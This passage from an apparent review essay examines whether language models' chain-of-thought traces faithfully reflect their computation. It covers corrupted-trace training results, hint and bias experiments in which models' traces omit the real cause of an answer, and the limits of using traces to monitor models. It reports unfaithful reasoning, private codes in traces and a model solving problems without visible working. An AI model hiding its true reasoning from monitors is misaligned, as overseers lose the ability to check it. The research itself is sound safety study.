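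The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the test included problems that needed up to 23. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, because the arithmetic wraps around at 23 and zero is a common result.

| Traces in training | 1–15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
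| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped model scored 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% for the model that wrote no trace. Short problems account for most of both scores. The swapped model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with 15. On problems harder than any in training, it scored little better than it would have by always answering zero, while the model trained on correct traces scored between 58% and 83%.

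In the mazes, by contrast, swapped traces often helped more than correct ones on unfamiliar problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the two tests became harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout in a grid of the same size, whereas the harder word problems needed a longer chain of dependent calculations. A network can do only a limited number of dependent steps before it outputs a token. Once a problem needs more steps than that, the trace has to carry intermediate results, which a trace about another problem can't do.

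This explains why swapped traces failed on long word problems, but not why they beat having no trace by 73 points in the original mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues tested mazes that required longer searches, but only with a model trained on correct traces, and its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%. Running the same test with swapped traces would show whether the explanation also holds for mazes.

Puduppully and colleagues randomly scrambled the contents of the first tenth of the sentences in the training traces and left the rest intact. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, yet it performed as well as the model trained on correct traces, even on the hardest problems. The scrambled text still contained the names and numbers, so it may have remained useful to the model even though a reader could no longer make sense of it.

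### Damaged content and damaged order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a much larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 long mathematical reasoning traces from another model. They used both intact traces and versions damaged in various ways. The model's average score on four mathematics tests was 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on the intact traces.

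Training on traces that ended in wrong answers gave 63.1% accuracy, and replacing 70% of the digits with random ones gave 62.0%. Shuffling the steps in every trace gave 56.1%, no better than the untrained model. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters, while its content has minimal impact.

Their conclusion understates the role of content. Wrong answers reduced the gain from training by a third, and randomising 70% of the digits reduced it by 45%. When they randomised every digit, the average score fell to 2.7%. These figures are rough, because one of the four tests has only 30 questions, but the effect of order is clear enough. It matches the prompting experiments, in which incoherent steps lowered performance more than invalid ones.

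Kambhampati and colleagues cite the study by Li and colleagues as evidence that models tolerate noise in their training traces. The shuffling result gives less support to Kambhampati and colleagues' view. A shuffled trace keeps all the phrases that make text sound like reasoning, such as "wait" and "let me think again", so those phrases can't be what the model needed. Li and colleagues also removed the sentences containing such phrases, which lowered the average score by only 3.3 points.

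Reinforcement learning can largely undo the effects of bad training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put realistic mistakes into solutions to GSM8K problems and trained a one-billion-parameter model on them. They counted a question as solved if either of two attempts was right. As the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60%, whatever examples the model had been trained on before.

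The initial fall isn't all due to bad reasoning, since many of the corrupted examples also had wrong answers. Examples with correct reasoning but a wrong answer caused the largest fall.

Misra and colleagues also tried starting with eight short examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 69.30%, compared with 60.93% when it started with eight correct additions and 35.00% when it started with no examples. They interpret this to mean that the examples teach form and reinforcement learning then supplies the reasoning. This resembles the view that examples in prompts teach format, but the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset. The scores also measure only final answers, not whether the model's traces became valid.

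### How far the training results reach

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that traces need not have a meaning that people can interpret, though they don't rule it out. They conclude that nobody should rely on traces to judge an answer or to monitor a model for safety, and they recommend checking the solution itself. They also report a study by their group in which people who saw a model's trace were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

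One of their arguments is about the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes writes partway through a problem. A person may say "aha" because of a sudden change of mind. They argue that a model has no lasting internal state that could change in this way, since the only difference at its next step is one more word of text. But the computation that produced the word could still have registered that an approach was working. Finding out whether it did would require looking inside the network.

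The training experiments mostly involve small models that learned a single artificial task from scratch, which is the most direct objection to them. Puduppully and colleagues say that extending their results directly to the most advanced systems is unwarranted. But Kambhampati and colleagues cite other work by their group in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models answered factual questions better after training on incorrect traces than after training on correct ones. The Qwen3-8B maze results point the other way.

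The swapped-trace models show that a model *can* give right answers after meaningless traces when its training rewards it for doing so, but not how often this happens with ordinary training. By contrast, when models were trained on correct traces and tested on familiar problems, 97.7% of their correct maze answers came with a valid trace, as did 99.5% of their correct answers to word problems with 15 operations.

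Validity declined on harder problems. For word problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces, even though the model had been trained only on valid ones. A monitor that had learned to trust the model's traces on easier problems would be wrong to trust them on these.

But Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the traces were faithful, and their breakdown of the errors shows why an invalid trace can still be faithful. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers, 377 used the wrong input at some step. In 353 of these, following the written steps still leads to the correct answer, either because the wrong step gave the right value or because a later step multiplied the error by zero. The model may therefore have reached its answer by the steps it wrote, including the mistake.

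## Whether invalid examples are evidence that stated reasoning is unfaithful

Since even an invalid trace can be faithful, invalid reasoning in the prompt is weak evidence that a trace is unfaithful. It is still tempting to argue from it like this:

1. Invalid exemplars improve accuracy nearly as much as valid ones.
2. So the content of the reasoning doesn't matter.
3. So a model's stated reasoning doesn't reflect the computation behind its answer.

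The second step is already too strong, because text-davinci-002 lost most or all of the benefit of exemplars when their reasoning was irrelevant or jumbled. The larger problem is that "reasoning" changes meaning between the second step and the third, from the text a person wrote about Leah's chocolates to the text the model wrote about the baker's rolls, which Wang's group never altered.

The argument therefore also assumes that a model which disregards the logic of its exemplars disregards the logic of its own steps. There is no obvious reason to believe this. Leah's chocolates have no bearing on the number of rolls, so a model that ignores bad arithmetic about them may just be ignoring irrelevant information. The 32 in its own trace is relevant, because the next step needs it.

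### Two models with the same scores

Two models given the invalid exemplars and then the question about the baker's rolls could write the same text but compute the answer differently. The *step-using* model writes 12 + 20 = 32 and then uses the written 32 to work out that 32 − 15 = 17. The *decorating* model works out 17 internally and writes the same two lines only because the exemplars contained lines like them. If the models write the same text for every question, they get the same scores, and both could match the results of Wang's group exactly.

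A decorating model might still benefit from exemplars with reasoning. Writing more text might give the network more time to compute, since it runs again for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, or worked solutions might prompt the model to imitate someone careful. Later experiments count against both explanations, at least for the models they tested, but the 2022 scores don't rule them out. If the scores are equally likely with either kind of model, they give no reason to favour one over the other.

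Replacing the written 32 with 42 would distinguish them, because the step-using model would answer 27 and the decorating model would still answer 17.

The invalid exemplars weakly support the sceptical point that the look of a trace is poor evidence of what its steps do. They were enough to elicit fluent, mostly valid steps, which both imagined models would write. This removes a reason for trusting traces, but it isn't evidence that they are unfaithful.

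### Influences that traces leave out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues also altered the exemplars in a prompt, but their experiment does provide evidence about whether generated traces are faithful. They reordered the options in multiple-choice exemplars so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as (A). Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The traces contained no mention of the pattern, even when it led a model to a wrong option. In those cases, the trace still contained a detailed argument for the wrong option.

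Turpin's group put the correct option at (A) in every exemplar. They compared answers with and without this pattern, found that it influenced them, and then checked whether the traces mentioned it. Moving the correct option to (A) doesn't make the reasoning for it any less valid, so a prompt full of valid reasoning can still lead to an unfaithful trace. Wang's group checked whether traces were correct, but not whether they left out an influence on the answer.

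Leaving out an influence doesn't always make a trace unfaithful. Leah's chocolates may have influenced how the model answered the question about the baker, but a reader wouldn't expect the trace to mention them. The omission matters in Turpin's experiment because the trace gives a different reason for the answer, and a reader would take that reason to be the real one.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports a similar test of models trained to reason at length. The researchers put hints to the answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. The researchers caution that these questions didn't require written reasoning.

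*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such tests treat every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithfulness, which assumes that a network's computation can be cleanly written out as a series of steps. This is a good objection to requiring that a trace mention everything, but it is weaker when a hint changed the answer, because even a simplified account should include the main cause.

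Some unfaithful traces are easier to spot than others. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes between traces that openly rely on a bias, traces that mention the bias but dismiss it, and traces that never mention it. In some of the unfaithful traces, the model reasoned accurately towards the correct answer and then gave the biased one. A reader could notice that mismatch without looking inside the network.

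### Unfaithful traces on ordinary questions

Hints and reordered options are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem in plain questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2026). They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

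When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered "no". It answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. In other cases, models cited different release dates for the same film depending on which way round the question was asked.

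Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors fit a broader tendency to answer "yes" or "no". The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

The reversed wording might make a model recall different facts, and its trace could then accurately report what it recalled, even if those facts were wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the explanation that the model leans towards an answer and then justifies it, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the network's activity before the trace began, though they call this evidence preliminary. A low rate of contradictory answers doesn't show that the other traces were faithful, because a model whose stated reasoning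 played no part in producing its answers would still pass the test if it always got both questions right.

### Changing the model's own steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to the test that would distinguish the two imagined models. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write traces for eight multiple-choice tests, then altered the traces to see whether its answers changed.

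In "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning", researchers cut a model's traces short after each sentence and asked for an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model's answers with and without the trace differed more than 60% of the time. On three tests of fairly easy science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. The same model could therefore depend heavily on its trace for one task and hardly at all for another.

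They also inserted mistakes. In one problem, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model carried on from there, got 6%, and chose 4.67% from the options. (They describe this as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer.)

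A mistake inserted in a model's trace differs from an invalid exemplar because it is in the working for the question being answered, so a model that uses its working should go wrong. Bad reasoning about Leah in an exemplar gives the model no wrong number to use in the question about the baker. A model that uses its working could therefore be unaffected by every invalid exemplar and still carry forward every mistake inserted in its own trace. If the answer doesn't change after a mistake is inserted, the result is harder to interpret, because the model writes the rest of the trace itself and may have corrected the mistake.

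The table shows four of the eight tests. The reliance scores are averages of how often the answer changed when the researchers shortened the trace or inserted a mistake, so zero means the answer never changed.

| Test | Reliance (shortened) | Reliance (mistake) | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
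| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point. On HellaSwag, it lowered accuracy. The accuracy gained from a trace is therefore a poor measure of how much the model relies on it, which is another reason not to infer reliance from the 2022 scores.

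Replacing the whole trace with dots brought no improvement over having no trace, so this model wasn't just benefiting from extra time to compute. Rewording the trace made little difference, which counts against a hidden code in its phrasing. Lanham and colleagues also cite evidence from Wei's group against the idea that a worked solution helps by making the model imitate a more careful writer. These results make it unlikely that the traces were only decoration on tasks such as AQuA, though they may well have been on easy science questions.

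### Causal reliance and faithfulness

Lanham's tests measure *causal reliance*, meaning whether changing the trace changes the answer. A model can rely on a trace that is unfaithful. Suppose a model's bias towards "yes" makes it write the wrong release date for a film, and it then compares the dates and answers "yes". Changing the date would change the answer, but the trace doesn't show why the model wrote that date.

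A trace can also be accurate even if the model doesn't use it to reach its answer. A model might internally add 12 and 20, subtract 15, and write down those steps. Changing the written 32 would have no effect on the answer, but the trace would still describe what the model did. Barez and colleagues wouldn't call this trace faithful, because they also require the answer to depend on the written steps.

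Evidence from real models also distinguishes reliance on a trace from faithfulness. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model strongly favoured one answer from the start, its answers mostly stayed the same with and without a trace. Unfaithfulness on its own was more common when the initial preference was weak. A low reliance score is therefore not a dependable measure of unfaithfulness.

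### Which steps a model uses

More recently, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined traces step by step in nine models with downloadable weights. After each step, the researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it favoured the correct answer, and compared this with whether the trace had stated that answer yet. The estimate and the trace matched on 61.9% of steps on average. In the most common kind of mismatch, the estimate had stopped changing but the model kept writing.

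This measures timing, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. Once the step-using model has written "32 − 15", its internal activity may already favour 17 before it writes that number. That would count as a mismatch even though the trace accurately describes the calculation.

Li and colleagues also replaced one step at a time with text from another problem's trace. Replacing a step written after the estimate had settled changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps lowered it by about two. They conclude that the models were ignoring the steps written after that point. But the 0.2-point average combines opposite effects, since replacing these steps raised accuracy by 9.7 points on a test of tracking shuffled objects and lowered it by 8.8 on a logic test. If the models had been ignoring the steps, accuracy shouldn't have changed much on either test.

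They report that traces matched the internal estimates less well on the tasks where written reasoning helped most, which would be a problem for anyone relying on traces to oversee a model. However, this result depends on a single planning test. Without it, the correlation changes from −0.42 to +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Replacing one step can also make a model seem to use its trace less than it does, because the same information may appear elsewhere in the trace. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied the carries that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct writes when it adds long numbers. Blocking the model from attending to the line that used a carry disrupted the relevant digit little more than blocking a random line did. But the line before usually contained the same carry, and blocking both lines disrupted the digit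 significantly more than blocking a random pair did.

A model can therefore do without a single written step and still use the working that contains it. Dalton cautions that blocking the two lines also disturbed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so losing the carry may not explain the whole effect. An earlier version of the same model was also sensitive to its written carries but didn't gain as much accuracy from its traces, so a model can use a step without using it well.

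### What a trace can tell a reader

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation unless someone has verified that its steps influence the answer, that the answer depends on them, and that they include all the critical causes. The evidence from Turpin's group supports this position much better than invalid exemplars do. Barez and colleagues also point to traces that contradict themselves. A model might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16, then use the correct length of 13 in the next step without comment. The written steps don't explain where the 13 came from. Barez and colleagues still recommend using traces for communication and monitoring, but they don't consider a trace sufficient evidence on its own.

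A more radical view is that readers misunderstand what chain-of-thought text is for. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to someone whose memory is wiped every ten seconds, but who can read a whiteboard and add one word to it before each wipe. The notes let the person solve a long problem, but they needn't include every mental calculation, and some may be in a private code.

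Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that calculates each number from the earlier ones needs the 14 to get the 42, but the list doesn't show what calculation it performs. The program could store the earlier numbers as 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and subtract ten from each before using it. The result would depend on the stored numbers, but they would mislead anyone who read them literally.

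The example shows that text can support a computation without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that language models normally work this way. Levy and colleagues treat it as established that traces are not faithful explanations, but the experiments show only that some are unfaithful, at rates that vary greatly between models and tasks. A list of correct intermediate results may also be a useful partial explanation.

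*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) provides evidence on both sides. Zhu, Wang and Sui trained a small Qwen model to multiply large numbers. Without written steps, its accuracy began to drop at three-digit numbers and it failed completely on larger ones, but with them it was almost always right. Removing the words from the training traces and leaving only numbers and symbols did not reduce accuracy, so the prose wasn't essential.

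The numbers, however, had their usual meaning. When the researchers changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the working for 8,493 × 7, the model's result changed from 59,451 to 59,471, as it would in ordinary long multiplication. Such changes didn't always affect the result this way, most often because the model took a shortcut, as when it multiplied a number by 1 by copying it and ignored the altered carry. The model had also learned this method in training, so the result doesn't show that general-purpose models use their traces as closely.

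This supports the view that traces are most informative when a task is too hard to do without them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long sequences of dependent steps have to pass through the written text, and Puduppully and colleagues argue the same about long word problems. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* explains a similar distinction, made by Scott Emmons and colleagues, between chains of thought that justify an answer and those that compute it. A model can copy the answer from a simple hint and justify it afterwards, but a hint that takes real work to use may force some of that work into the trace.

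METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that traces can't be taken at face value, but argues that they may still contain enough information to monitor a model in practice. METR, which evaluates AI systems, treats the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning. On this view, a trace can be incomplete and still be useful for monitoring, as long as it shows the parts of the work that matter for safety.

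The level of difficulty at which a model needs a trace is rising quickly. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.
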